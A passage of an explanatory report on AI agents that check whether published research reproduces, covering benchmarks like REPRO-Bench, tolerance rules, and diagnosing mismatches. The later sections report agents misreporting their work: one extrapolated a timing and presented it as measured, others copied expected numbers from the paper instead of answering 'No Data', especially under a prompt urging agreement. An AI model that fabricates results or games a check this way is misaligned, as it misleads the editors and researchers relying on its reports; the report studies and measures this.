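PaperRepro beat the baseline only on the easy packages. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy on harder packages mainly to the difficulty of running the code. This probably explains much of the drop, because on hard packages PaperRepro gave a 1 to more than half of the papers that should have received a different score. But the hard packages also contain 18 of the 30 papers with a correct score of 2, which PaperRepro seldom recognised across the whole benchmark, so some of the drop may come from the mix of papers.

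### The lack of results for newer models

All of these scores come from GPT-4o, which was more than two years old by late 2026. There appear to be no published results for a 2026 model on the full REPRO-Bench task, so it is not known how well current agents would do on it.

The closest test is in *ARA* (Riehl, Marin and colleagues, 2026), which used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system reads only the paper, not the data or code. It maps out the datasets, methods, experiments and results, and rates whether the paper describes them fully enough for someone else to redo the work. *ARA* compares these ratings with REPRO-Bench's scores and reports an accuracy of 60.71%.

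This figure is much higher than PaperRepro's 44.6%, but the two can't be measuring the same thing. Riehl and colleagues also report that their system's ratings were wrong by an average of 1.19 levels across the 112 papers, or about 133 levels in total. If 60.71% of the ratings had been exactly right, the other 44 papers would account for all 133 levels, an average of just over three each. That is impossible, because a rating on a scale from 1 to 4 can be wrong by at most three levels.

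One possible explanation is that the researchers treated each rating as four yes-or-no questions: is the score 1, is it 2, is it 3, is it 4? A wrong rating would still earn half marks, because it gets two of the four questions right. A score of 60.71% would then mean exactly 24 correct ratings out of 112, or 21.4%, the same as CORE-Agent. Under the same scoring, always answering 4 would earn 71.4%.

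Whatever the explanation, the test is weak evidence of how well Gemini 3.1 Pro could audit these papers. A well-written paper can come with faulty code, and a system that isn't given the code cannot find the fault. Riehl and colleagues note that full reproduction attempts can reveal problems invisible in the text.

Newer agents would probably raise far fewer false alarms than PaperRepro, since so many of its false alarms came from trouble running the code, which Claude Code handled well in the tests by Alizadeh and colleagues. But those tests included no wrong published results, so they don't show how often Claude Code would recognise a paper that deserves a 1, or notice the small coding errors that separate a 2 from a 4.

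## Comparing reproduced results with reported ones

An agent that has run a paper's code still has to decide whether the output agrees with the paper. Human curators treat this as a separate job, and *Output Review*, a UCLA Data Science Center lesson for people who check reproduction packages, places it after the code has run without errors. Comparing one number with one output file is trivial, but comparing several tables with a folder of output takes a series of small decisions, and a mistake in any of them can make a sound result look wrong.

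### From the printed table to the output file

The agent first has to read the reported result from the paper, usually a PDF. Kohler and colleagues used the language model GPT-5-mini to extract the numbers from every table in 48 papers, working from images of the pages. They checked 24 of the tables by hand and found no mistakes in those printed upright, but the model occasionally got the second or third decimal wrong in tables printed sideways or spread over several pages. An auditor could mistake such an error for a rounding mistake in the paper.

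Next, the agent has to find the matching output. Some scripts display a figure without saving it. Others produce dozens of files without indicating which table each belongs to. In six of the 32 cases where PaperRepro wrongly failed a sound paper, the code had finished running, but the system couldn't match the files to the findings or hadn't saved the results it needed.

The agent then matches the rows and columns in the output to those in the paper. The output may call a variable "treat_post" where the paper says "trained workers, after the course", or it may include rows that the paper leaves out. The units can differ too. Kohler and colleagues looked informally at reproduced coefficients (the estimated size and direction of an effect) that were far from the published ones. Most of these gaps seemed to come from units, such as when a paper reports dollars but the dataset records cents.

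Some results also change from run to run because the analysis draws random numbers. Authors can set a seed, the starting point for the random number generator, to fix the draws, but this doesn't always work. *Reproducible computing in R with Nix and {rix}* (Oset, 2026) describes how new versions of the statistics language R have changed the random numbers it generates. Even with the same code, packages and seed, results can differ slightly between operating systems. An auditor therefore has to accept some differences, and the paper being audited rarely gives guidance on how large they can be. Running the code several times, as the CORE-Bench team did, shows how much the results vary on one computer, but not between computers.

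### How the tolerance changes the verdict

The social class paper in REPRO-Bench, where 3.848456 seems to have been rounded to 3.85 and then to 3.9, shows how much depends on the tolerance. Software doesn't always round a final 5 up, so 3.85 might not become 3.9. CRAN's *Rounding in depth*, a guide on the main website for R packages, shows R rounding 1.85 to 1.9 but 1.45 to 1.4. Computers can't store most decimal fractions exactly, so the stored number is usually slightly above or below the one on the screen.

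Suppose an auditor reruns the code, gets 3.848456 and compares it with the reported 3.9. Several reasonable rules give different answers.

| Rule | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Equal after rounding to one decimal place | 3.8 and 3.9 | Mismatch |
| Within 0.05 of the reported value | Difference of 0.0515 | Mismatch |
| Within 0.1 of the reported value | Difference of 0.0515 | Match |
| Within 1% | Difference of 1.3% | Mismatch |
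| Within 2% | Difference of 1.3% | Match |
| Within 2%, after rounding to one decimal place | Difference of 2.6% | Mismatch |

On REPRO-Bench's scale, a match would suggest a score of 4 and a mismatch a score of 3. The strict rules catch the authors' slip, but they would also flag many harmless differences caused by random draws. A 2% tolerance would accept most of those differences, but it would also miss the slip.

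A single tolerance also doesn't suit numbers that are used in different ways. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If a paper reports 0.049 and the rerun gives 0.051, the numbers differ by only 4%, but the result is no longer significant. A 4% change in the participants' average age would rarely matter.

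### Letting a model judge

PaperRepro leaves the comparison to a language model. Zhang and colleagues split the work between four agents, which pass files to each other:

1. The setup agent reads the instructions and code, works out which scripts produce each finding and in what order they must run, and installs the necessary software.
2. The execution agent runs the scripts and fixes errors. It edits copies of the scripts so that they save every relevant result as a file, and it writes a summary of its changes, the output files and any faults it noticed in the code.
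3. The scoring agent extracts each reported table or figure from the paper as an image, finds the matching output with the help of the summary, and compares the two. It combines this comparison with the execution agent's opinion of the code to choose a score from 1 to 4.
4. The report agent writes up the evidence for a human reader. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their benchmark tests, which need only a score.

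Running is separated from judging mainly because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. An agent that has just spent 40 steps installing software has a long record of commands and error messages, and the two numbers it needs to compare may be hard to find among them. The scoring agent starts with the results and a short summary. The saved files also let a person check what the scoring agent saw.

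In ablation tests of this design, Zhang and colleagues removed or merged parts of the system and ran each version on 30 randomly chosen papers. The percentages imply the counts below, including 24 sound papers (those whose correct score was 2, 3 or 4).

| Version (GPT-4o, March 2026) | Exact score correct | Sound papers given a 2, 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 13 of 30 (43.3%) | 17 of 24 |
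| One agent sets up and runs | 10 of 30 (33.3%) | 14 of 24 |
| One agent runs and scores | 9 of 30 (30.0%) | 11 of 24 |
| No tool for editing scripts | 11 of 30 (36.7%) | 10 of 24 |
| No tool for extracting tables and figures | 12 of 30 (40.0%) | 16 of 24 |
| Scorer can't view images directly | 8 of 30 (26.7%) | 11 of 24 |

Merging running and scoring lowered the system's score by 13.3 percentage points, or four papers. Removing direct access to images lowered it by five papers. These differences could easily be luck. Even if the merged version lost four papers and gained none, a split that one-sided would happen by chance one time in eight, or one time in 16 for five papers. The full system's own score also varies, since it got 14 papers right in a separate experiment on 30 papers. All five changes made the results worse, which is some evidence that the design helps, but the ablations can't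 show which part matters most.

The last column is more informative. Zhang and colleagues use it to measure whether the system can run the code, but the image viewer belongs to the scoring agent, which starts only after the code has run. Without the viewer, the scoring agent had to ask a second model about each image, and the number of sound papers that passed fell from 17 to 11. Unless the runs went much worse that time, most of those six papers failed because of the comparison. So a PaperRepro score of 1 doesn't always mean that the code failed to run.

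A model can recognise a figure with different axis labels or ignore an extra row in a table, but nobody knows what tolerance it applies. Zhang and colleagues also tried PaperRepro on a figure from a *Nature* paper about access to electricity. The original analysis repeats a model 500 times, which they cut to two to save time. The system still gave the figure a 4 and described it as visually and numerically consistent with the original. The two figures look nearly identical, and the shortcut may have changed very little, but comparing two images can't establish that the numbers behind them agree.

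### Comparing with fixed rules

Kohler and colleagues compared results using arithmetic instead of a model's judgement. Their agents had a harder task than PaperRepro's, because they had to rebuild each analysis from the paper's methods and the data, without the original code. Their April 2026 study started with 109 papers that the Institute for Replication had examined. Of these, 59 had reproduced perfectly, and excluding those without usable data or readable tables left 48 papers from ten economics and political science journals. They contain 222 tables with 14,214 entries, including 5,149 coefficients.

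A language model first described each paper's methods without giving any of the results. The agent received this description, the data and a copy of every table with the numbers removed, and wrote a Python program to fill in the blanks. The researchers could then compare the original and reproduced tables cell by cell.

The blank tables make the comparison much easier than in most audits. They show the agent which numbers to produce and where each one belongs, so nobody has to search through output files and match up labels afterwards, as an auditor who runs the paper's own code must.

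Each reproduced number is rounded to the same number of decimals as the original and then graded. An A means a difference of less than 2%, a B less than 20%, a C less than 40% and a D less than 60%. A number that is further off or has the wrong sign gets an E, and a missing number gets an F. The 3.848456 from the social class paper would get a B, but without the rounding it would get an A.

Percentage differences are unreliable near zero, so the program grades original values smaller than 0.001 by absolute difference instead. This can produce odd grades. If the original is 0.0008, a reproduced value of 0.0025 gets an A despite being about three times as large, while −0.0001 gets an E because its sign is different. The program can also rescale a number that is off by roughly a power of ten, to handle differences in units such as dollars and cents. In an audit, the same adjustment could hide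 a misplaced decimal point in the paper.

The researchers tested seven combinations of model and scaffold. The best was GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. The results look much better by some standards than by others.

| Standard | Best result |
|---|---|
| Coefficient has the same sign | 91% of coefficients |
| Coefficient is within 1.96 standard errors | Over 80% of coefficients |
| Coefficient is identical after rounding | Over 40% of coefficients |
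| Whole table gets an A | About a quarter of tables |
| Whole paper gets an A | About a fifth of papers |

Most published coefficients in the sample are positive, so an agent that always guessed "positive" would get the sign right 68% of the time. The weakest combination, GPT-5.4 in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, did only a little better, at 75%. The same model finished first in the OpenCode scaffold, but OpenCode used far more computation, which may explain part of its lead.

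The second standard is enough to check whether an agent reached roughly the same conclusion as the paper, but it's too loose for finding errors. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample of people to another. Suppose a paper reports that a course raises wages by 5%, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. A reproduced effect of 6.5% would count as close enough, since it is only 1.5 standard errors away. But the agent used the same data as the paper, so the difference must come from the analysis rather than from sampling.

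All these percentages also leave out numbers the agent failed to produce. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode filled in 86% of the coefficients it was scored on, so if the missing ones counted as failures, it would have the right sign for about 78%. When the researchers included missing entries in the grades, a different combination scored highest on whole papers.

Averaging can also hide a serious error from auditors. An A is worth five points and an E one point, and a table gets an A if its average is at least 4.5. A table with 19 perfect numbers and one coefficient with the wrong sign averages 4.8, so it gets an A. That grade is badly misleading if the coefficient is the paper's main finding. Many of the other 19 numbers might be less important, such as sample sizes and control variables.

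The same agent can also produce different results from one run to the next. Kohler and colleagues ran two agents three times on 20 papers. More than 80% of tables stayed within one grade across runs, but 25–32% of the pairs of individual coefficients differed by more than 1.96 standard errors. A single rebuilt analysis that contradicts a paper is therefore weak evidence that the paper is wrong, even when the rule for comparing them is clear.

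Anyone can inspect fixed rules, apply them again and get the same grade. But a language model still reads the original tables, and the rules don't work well for every kind of result. Kohler and colleagues also reproduced figures but reported no scores for them, because they weren't confident that current models could compare images fairly, as PaperRepro requires them to do.

### Checking without AI

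Metacheck can do the whole job with ordinary programming. *Package 'metacheck'* (DeBruine, Mesquida and colleagues, 2026) documents how it runs a package. If one script writes a file that another script reads, Metacheck runs the first one first. It changes file paths that worked only on the author's computer. If it can't determine which of two files a script needs, it leaves the path alone and flags the problem. When a script fails because a variable doesn't exist, Metacheck looks for another script that creates the variable and tries again.

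It also labels a script that stops with an error differently from one that needs a missing data file or a software package that is no longer available. This matters for the verdict because only the first is likely to be a mistake in the analysis.

The 20% Statistician demonstrated the check in October 2026 on two versions of a small classroom study. Students named the ink colours of words, and the paper compares how long they took when the word and the colour matched with how long they took when they didn't. In the good version, the code inserts every number into the text automatically. The bad version contains deliberate errors. The author typed the results by hand, some of them don't come from the code, and the code crashes before the last analysis. The author also removed a value before calculating the reported results and didn't tell the reader, but the shared data still include it. The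 demonstration shows how the check works, but two versions of one simple paper are too few to show how often it would be right about ordinary papers.

Metacheck follows fixed rules at every step, so it can't hallucinate a match between reproduced and reported results, and an editor can trace how it reached its conclusion. But those rules also limit what it can handle. It runs only R and Python code, while 27 of the 48 papers in Kohler and colleagues' sample used mainly Stata, 13 used mainly R and none used Python. An agent can run Stata code if the software is installed, and it can improvise when a package is organised in a way that Metacheck's programmers didn't anticipate.

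The approaches can also be combined, with a model finding the right table and output file and a fixed rule comparing the numbers. That would make the tolerance explicit without requiring every package to follow the same format. The combination still wouldn't explain why the numbers differ. In the bad version of the classroom study, a comparison can show that the reported average differs from the one the code produces, but the auditor would have to work out separately that the author had deleted a value.

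## Diagnosing why results do not match

A mismatch counts against a paper only if the paper, its code or its data caused it. The agent may instead have edited a script badly, installed the wrong version of a program or overlooked a file, and the mismatch would look much the same. To find the cause, an auditor has to change one thing at a time and check whether the results then match.

### Six causes and how to tell them apart

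| Cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own mistake | Start again from the untouched package, preferably with a different agent or a person | The gap disappears or changes |
| Software environment | Run the same code with the authors' software versions | The gap closes although the code is the same |
| Missing data | Search the whole package, and compare the sample size with the paper's | A required file is absent, or the sample is too small |
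| Error in the code | Read the code against the paper, correct the suspected fault and nothing else, and rerun | The code contradicts the paper, and the correction moves the result |
| Reporting error | Check the neighbouring numbers in the same table | They all match, and the odd one out looks like a slip, such as 0.034 for −0.034 |
| Chance | Repeat the run with different random draws | The reported number lies within the spread of the runs |

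It makes sense to rule out the agent's own mistakes first, because the other tests assume that it ran the analysis faithfully. The test for chance also needs a rule for how much spread to allow. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, set out such a rule for machine learning experiments, whose results vary because training involves random numbers. They write a reproduced number as

Y = μ + D + ε

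Here μ is the average result the experiment would give if someone ran it repeatedly, exactly as specified. D is the shift from doing something different, such as using the wrong settings, and ε is random variation. The published number is also one random draw, so it may not equal μ.

To estimate the random part, five people ran each experiment independently on separate servers, with help from coding agents. The rule accepts any number within about three standard deviations of their average, or within 1% of the average if that range is wider. Suppose the five runs give accuracies of 78%, 79%, 80%, 81% and 82%. The accepted range is then roughly 75.2% to 84.8%, so a reported accuracy of 84% would pass even though no run reached it. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the true spread, so the range has to be wide, and a modest error in a noisy experiment can go undetected. Repetition doesn't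 reveal D either, because an agent that uses the wrong dataset will get nearly the same wrong number on every run.

Wang and colleagues applied the rule to 1,463 results from 36 papers that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, selected as Spotlights in 2026.

| Outcome of the human runs | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported number within the accepted range | 1,029 | 70.3% |
| Code ran, but the reported number was outside the range | 183 | 12.5% |
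| Missing files, software problems or faulty code stopped the run | 186 | 12.7% |
| Too much computing power needed, or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

Reporting only that 434 results "failed to reproduce" would group very different cases together. For 251 of them (58%), nobody obtained a number to compare with the paper.

A clear fault in the released code may not affect the published finding. In one image recognition paper, the code labelled all 10,000 validation images as the same class. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran it and got a loss (a measure of error) of 8.898, while the paper reported 2.303. With the images sorted into their true classes, the loss was 2.288. The researchers presumably had a correctly sorted copy on their own computers, so the fault affected only the release and not the published number.

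Sometimes the paper leaves out a detail. One paper didn't explain how to combine four distances into a single score, and Sonnet 5 added them up and got 60, but the intended score was their average, 15. Another paper gives a learning rate (a training setting) of 0.0001, while its code uses 0.001. An auditor can find this conflict by reading the two side by side, but would have to run the experiment with each value to work out which one probably produced the published results.

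Wang and colleagues had four models try to reproduce the 1,029 results that the human runs had confirmed, first with the released code and then with a refined package prepared by Claude Opus 5. The package contained repaired code, installation instructions, launch scripts and a guide to the unclear settings. With the released code, 643 of the 4,116 attempts produced no number in the accepted range. With the refined package, 558 of those failures (87%) became successes, including 348 where the agent had first obtained a number that disagreed with the paper. Since people had reproduced all the results involved, it would have been wrong to treat any of the 643 failures as evidence against the papers.

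### A race variable and the many spellings of Albuquerque

A coding error doesn't always create a mismatch. In REPRO-Bench's example of a serious coding error, the study treated people recorded as "other" as white, yet its results reproduced without difficulty.

Peter Christensen and Christopher Timmins published the final version of this study in 2022. It uses a US government experiment from 2012 in which pairs of trained testers asked estate agents about the same advertised homes. Each pair differed in race but was assigned equivalent characteristics. One of the main findings was that estate agents steered minority testers away from neighbourhoods with many high-income white households.

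Chen, Gangji and colleagues (2024), in *The Many Misspellings of Albuquerque*, reran the analysis at a replication event, rewriting the original R code in Stata. The estimates matched, which made an environment problem or a reporting error unlikely. R kept about 30 records without a city name but Stata dropped them, which barely changed the results.

They then found two problems that comparing results could not have revealed. The first was in the "racial minority" variable. The data use the numbers 1 to 5 for white, African American, Hispanic, Asian and other. The code set the variable to one only for groups 2 to 4, which gave testers in the "other" group a zero, the same as white testers.

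The second problem was in the city names. The analysis gives each city its own baseline, so that differences between cities don't look like discrimination. But people had typed the names by hand, and the code treated "Albuquerque", "albuquerque", "ALBUQUERQUE" and "Albququerque" as four cities. Cleaning the names reduced the number of cities from 1,757 to 1,074.

Chen and colleagues corrected each problem separately and then both together. The estimates below show how much lower the share of high-income white households was in the neighbourhoods recommended to minority testers than in those recommended to white testers, where it averaged 21%.

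| Correction | Difference in percentage points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.65 | Yes, at the 1% level |
| Race variable only | −2.34 | Yes, at the 1% level |
| City names only | −1.43 | Yes, at the 5% level |
| Both | −1.03 | No |

Hu and colleagues attribute the change in the study's major findings to the race variable, but for this result the misspelled city names mattered far more. An agent could have found the race problem by reading the code. The line that uses the city names looks reasonable, though, and goes wrong only because of the misspellings, so the agent would have had to look at the names in the data.

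The race variable may not have been a mistake. In *Response to “The Many Misspellings of Albuquerque”*, Christensen and Timmins (2024) explain that they grouped "other" testers with white testers on purpose. Many of these testers had names that suggested Hispanic origin but identified as neither Hispanic nor white, so Christensen and Timmins assumed that estate agents would not see them clearly as minority buyers. They accept that this made the analysis inconsistent, because elsewhere they treated "other" as a separate group. They also accept that the city names were a problem.

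The two teams disagree about the right correction. Chen and colleagues dropped the "other" testers, while Christensen and Timmins kept them as a separate group, arguing that dropping them also affects the estimates for everyone else in the same trials. The choice affects some results. When Chen and colleagues corrected only the race variable, they found no significant effects on the rankings of the elementary schools near the homes recommended to mothers. Christensen and Timmins corrected both problems and still found significant effects for African American and Asian testers and for minority testers as a whole, though not for Hispanic testers.

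Christensen and Timmins report that, of the 28 estimates the critics discuss, 18% (five) lost statistical significance after their corrections and 11% (three) gained it. The other 20 did not change in significance, and only one estimate was statistically different from the original. Both teams conclude that the evidence still supports the broad claim of discrimination. An auditor who considers that claim the major finding would say that it held up, while one asked about high-income neighbourhoods would say that the result did not. An agent that carried out all the reruns correctly would still have to choose between these verdicts.

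### Why agents failed sound papers and passed bad ones

The agents that Hu and colleagues tested on REPRO-Bench in 2025, all using GPT-4o, rarely got as far as such questions. The researchers read the logs of every case in which an agent gave the lowest score, 1, to a paper that deserved the highest, 4. They found four kinds of failure:

- **Misplaced files.** This was the most common. In one package, all the data were present, but two files were not in the folder where the code ran. AutoGPT and CORE-Agent concluded that the data were missing without searching the rest of the package.
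- **Unread logs.** Stata writes its error messages to a log file. SWE-Agent saw nothing on the screen and decided that the script did not produce consistent results.
- **Library problems.** The agent could not install the software that the code needed.
- **Faulty comparisons.** CORE-Agent wrote a script to compare the reproduced results with the paper's. The script contained an error and reported that matching results were different.

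In each case, the agent blamed the paper for a problem that the agent itself had caused or failed to solve. Most of these mistakes would have been easy to catch. A search for the file name would have found the missing data, and the reason the Stata script stopped was in the log.

Hu and colleagues also examined the opposite error, in which an agent gave a 4 to a paper that deserved a 1. The agent had both inspected the code and compared the results in only 42% of these cases. The housing study, whose results matched perfectly, shows why an auditor needs to do both. But doing both is not enough, since the agents in that 42% still passed a bad paper. One reason may be that they often read entire code files instead of concentrating on the relevant parts, which made errors harder to spot. Hu and colleagues don't give the equivalent percentage for bad papers that the agents caught, so it is hard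 to say how much the missing steps contributed to the errors.

PaperRepro, the later system, also gave failing scores to many sound papers. Its published percentages imply that only 17 of the 49 papers it scored 1 deserved that score. Zhang and colleagues' breakdown of the wrongly failed papers adds up to the remaining 32, which supports the calculation.

| Reason for the false accusation (GPT-4o) | Papers |
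|---|---|
| Setup failed because of missing software, incompatible versions or unclear instructions | 14 |
| Planning failed because the system chose the wrong starting script or order | 7 |
| Code finished, but the system didn't save the output or couldn't match it to a finding | 6 |
| The benchmark's own score may be wrong | 2 |
| The system couldn't repair the code | 2 |
| Time ran out | 1 |

In 24 of the 32 cases, problems with setup, planning, repairs or time prevented a usable run. Zhang and colleagues list no case in which PaperRepro obtained the right table and found different numbers in it. The most accurate verdict for these papers would have been "could not run", but REPRO-Bench's scale of 1 to 4 has no such option. A real auditing system could easily add one, which would probably prevent most of these false accusations.

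Failed runs may also account for some of the 17 correct verdicts. If runs failed as often for the 20 bad papers as for the others (32 of 92, or 35%), about seven of the bad papers would have received a 1 regardless of what was wrong with them.

The programming language made some difference. Among papers that deserved a score of 2, 3 or 4, PaperRepro gave a score in that range to 73.7% of those whose packages used only R and 61.4% of those whose packages used only Stata. The rate was highest, at 76.9%, for packages that used several languages, but the benchmark had only 17 of these. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers who combine languages may document their packages more carefully.

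PaperRepro gave the correct score to only 14% of the papers at level 2 (minor coding problems) and 11% of those at level 3 (minor reporting problems). It gave many of the level 2 papers a 4, the score for papers with no problems, and most of the level 3 papers a 1, the score for findings that fail. Minor reporting problems such as rounding errors can't explain a score of 1, so PaperRepro probably mistook its own difficulties with the code for faults in those papers too.

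### Human and AI teams on the same papers

People had far less trouble running the code, at least in 2024. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that the Institute for Replication ran between February and November 2024 with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few important results from a social science paper, look for coding errors and carry out two robustness checks.

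The human-only teams could not use AI, while the AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. The AI-led teams could not read the paper, the code or the data, and had to pass everything through ChatGPT. If ChatGPT couldn't run the analysis, they could run code on their own computers, but only code that ChatGPT had given them. The models were mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

| | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
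|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The organisers had already reproduced all the selected results with only small changes, such as updated file paths, so the 22 AI-led teams that failed had been given reproducible papers. PaperRepro likewise failed sound papers.

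A major error was one that could in theory affect the claims under examination, such as a mistake in the main variable. Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams, a statistically significant difference. The differences in minor errors were not statistically significant. Access to ChatGPT therefore did not help teams find major errors, and may have made them worse at it.

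It isn't clear why. In focus groups held the following year, members of AI-assisted teams said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the teams were no faster on average than those without it. Members of AI-led teams described invented reasoning, long debugging loops and ChatGPT losing track of earlier material. These accounts are weak evidence because only 25 people took part and they already knew the main results.

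The AI-led teams' main problem was that they missed errors. Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in false reports of errors, though this may be partly because many AI-led teams reported no errors at all. On average, teams missed 85% of the known errors. The adjusted estimates imply roughly 78% for human-only teams, 82% for AI-assisted teams and 93% for AI-led teams. Even the best group missed most of the known errors in a day's work, so human audits of this length would make a poor ground truth for scoring an agent.

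The experiment tested 2024 chatbots more than agents. An agent can search a package, read an error message and try again without a person passing files back and forth. In the 2026 test by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 fully reproduced 78.0% of the papers, so the 37% figure is out of date, although the two tests used different papers. The 2026 test did not measure error detection, so the gap in major errors may not have closed as much.

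### Checking another agent's reproduction

When agents can run the code, their mistakes become harder to see, because a flawed run can still finish and produce a number that looks like any other. One safeguard is to have a second agent check the first one's work, which Wang and colleagues tested in November 2026.

When another agent's reproduction matched a paper's numbers, an agent called the Auditor decided whether the reproduced numbers came from genuine runs of the specified experiment. A number could be invalid because the reproducing agent had copied it, measured something else, altered an input to the calculation, selected a favourable outcome or calculated the wrong statistic. The Auditor did not judge whether the papers themselves were valid.

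The Auditor first screened the records automatically for leads. A "Finder" then read the code, logs and output files and proposed specific violations, and a separate "Refuter" tried to overturn each one. A panel considered any evidence that remained contested. A result counted as invalid only if the violation materially changed the measurement and the attempt to refute it failed.

In one case, an agent reported that a model took 206 seconds to go through its training data once, as if it had measured this. It had measured about 32.5 seconds on part of the data and scaled that up to the full dataset. It had also edited the files after the program finished. Both numbers fell within the accepted range, so comparing them with the paper could not have revealed the substitution. The Auditor had to compare the report with the original record of the run.

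To check the Auditor, two people reviewed 818 results from eight randomly chosen papers, including results it had not flagged. They agreed that 39 were invalid. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of the Auditor, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Opus 5, against these judgements.

| | Codex | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid results caught | 31 of 39 | 24 of 39 |
| Invalid results missed | 8 | 15 |
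| False alarms among 779 valid results | 4 | 4 |
| Recall | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Precision | 88.6% | 85.7% |

When the Codex version of the Auditor flagged a problem, it was right about nine times in ten, compared with about one time in three for PaperRepro. PaperRepro had a recall of 85%, higher than either the Codex or the Claude version, but it also failed about a third of the papers that it should have passed. Both versions of the Auditor beat the majority baseline, with accuracy of 98.5% for Codex and 97.7% for Claude. Accuracy is a poor measure of the difference, though, because calling every result valid would be right 95.2% of the time.

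But the Auditor had an easier job than someone auditing a published paper. It had a precise description of each experiment and detailed records of what the other agent had done, including logs, timestamps and changes to the code. Authors rarely release anything comparable. The 39 invalid results also come from only eight papers, and multiple results can come from the same run, so one overlooked shortcut could account for several of the misses.

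The two versions differed much more on some models than on others. The table covers all the results that matched the paper when the agents worked from the released code.

| Model that did the reproduction | Results that agreed with the paper | Invalid according to Codex | Invalid according to Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 869 | 173 | 119 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 805 | 63 | 41 |
| Sonnet 5 | 838 | 51 | 4 |
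| Opus 5 | 961 | 43 | 0 |

Claude, which was using Opus 5, found nothing wrong with any of Opus 5's results. It may judge its own work too leniently, or miss shortcuts that it would take itself. Stronger models may also take subtler shortcuts, which would be harder for a weaker auditor to notice. Codex could be too strict, but this is less likely because 31 of the 35 results that it flagged and humans reviewed were invalid. Wang and colleagues don't break the human review down by the model that did the reproduction, so it can't show which explanation is right. Until someone tests this directly, it would be safer to have a model from a different developer check an agent's work.

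## What happens when the agent can see the expected answer

An auditor needs the paper to know what to check and what to compare its results with. But the paper also contains the number the auditor is supposed to obtain independently. An agent that is struggling with a package can report a match by copying that number or by adjusting the analysis until it produces the same one.

### Ten tasks with no answer

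Alizadeh and colleagues measured part of this problem with the ten SocSci-Repro-Bench tasks that lack the necessary data, where the correct answer is "No Data". For example, one paper estimates how many people cheat on online surveys, using a German and an American sample. The package contains only the German data, so the agent can calculate the German figure but should answer "No Data" for the American one.

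In the main test, the agents had the code and data but not the paper. The researchers repeated the test with the paper included, then again with the paper and a prompt that encouraged the agents to agree with it. They ran each version three times, giving 30 answers per version to the ten impossible tasks.

| Condition | Claude Code (Opus 4.6), all tasks | Claude Code, correct refusals | Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex), all tasks | Codex, correct refusals |
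|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data only | 93.4% | 30 of 30 | 62.1% | 30 of 30 |
| Paper added | 94.5% | 19 of 30 | 65.4% | 27 of 30 |
| Paper and confirmatory prompt | 94.1% | 21 of 30 | 74.1% | 18 of 30 |

When the agents could see the paper, correct refusals fell from 100% to 63.3% for Claude Code and from 100% to 90% for Codex. Alizadeh and colleagues explain that the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of recognising that they couldn't calculate it. Comparing the answer with the paper wouldn't expose this mistake, so an editor would see a successful reproduction of a result that couldn't be reproduced from the package.

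The problem is hard to see in the overall scores because the ten tasks make up less than 5% of the benchmark. With access to the paper, Claude Code made about four fewer correct refusals in an average run but gave about six more correct answers on other tasks, so its total score rose.

Even those gains are hard to interpret. The benchmark includes a reproducible result only if it matches the published one, so an agent that ran nothing and copied every answer from the paper could score up to 95.5%, higher than any score in the table. Seeing the paper may well have helped Codex understand badly organised packages, since the share of papers on which it failed to get a package working fell from 27.0% to 5.6%. But it could have copied some of its new answers from the PDF, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

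Ten tasks are too few to estimate how often this would happen in real audits. Three runs of the same task are not independent tests, because an agent that finds a tempting number in a paper once will probably find it again. Claude Code's 11 wrong answers came from at least four of the ten tasks, but possibly not many more. The experiment does show that an agent with a perfect record can start giving unsupported answers once it has the paper, but the exact rates of 63.3% and 90% are much less certain.

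### The effect of asking for agreement

The prompt in the third condition sounds like a request for careful science. Writing as the project's principal investigator, the researchers asked the agent to help measure uncertainty by trying "alternative analytically defensible approaches", and then to select the results that "most closely align with the analyses reported in the original paper".

Alizadeh and colleagues report that correct refusals fell from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex. These two drops of 30 percentage points are not directly comparable, because Claude Code's 100% comes from the test without the paper and Codex's 90% comes from the test with it.

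According to the description of the experiment, the agents had the paper when they received the confirmatory prompt, so the prompt's effect should be measured against the condition with the paper and the ordinary instructions. In that comparison, Codex's refusals still fall from 90% to 60%, but Claude Code's rise from 63.3% to 70%. A difference of two answers out of 30 doesn't show that the prompt helped Claude Code, but there is no sign that it did further harm. Claude Code's fall from 100% to 70% is the combined effect of the paper and the prompt, and the paper alone accounts for all of it.

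The prompt probably made Codex somewhat less accurate, but the evidence is thin. Codex gave nine more wrong answers than before. Alizadeh and colleagues don't give results for each task, so the extra errors could come from just three tasks that went wrong in all three runs. If only three tasks changed, they would all change in the same direction by chance one time in four. The evidence would be much stronger if the errors were spread over nine tasks.

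The prompt also told the agents that they had answered the same questions in previous runs, although they had no memory of those runs. This may have implied that every question had an answer, which would fit with another change in Codex's behaviour. The share of tasks for which it produced no answer fell from 12.2% with the paper alone to 0.5% with the prompt. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the pressure to reach a goal made Codex persist through errors, which is useful when the analysis can be done but harmful when it can't.

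### How 0.12 could become 0.18

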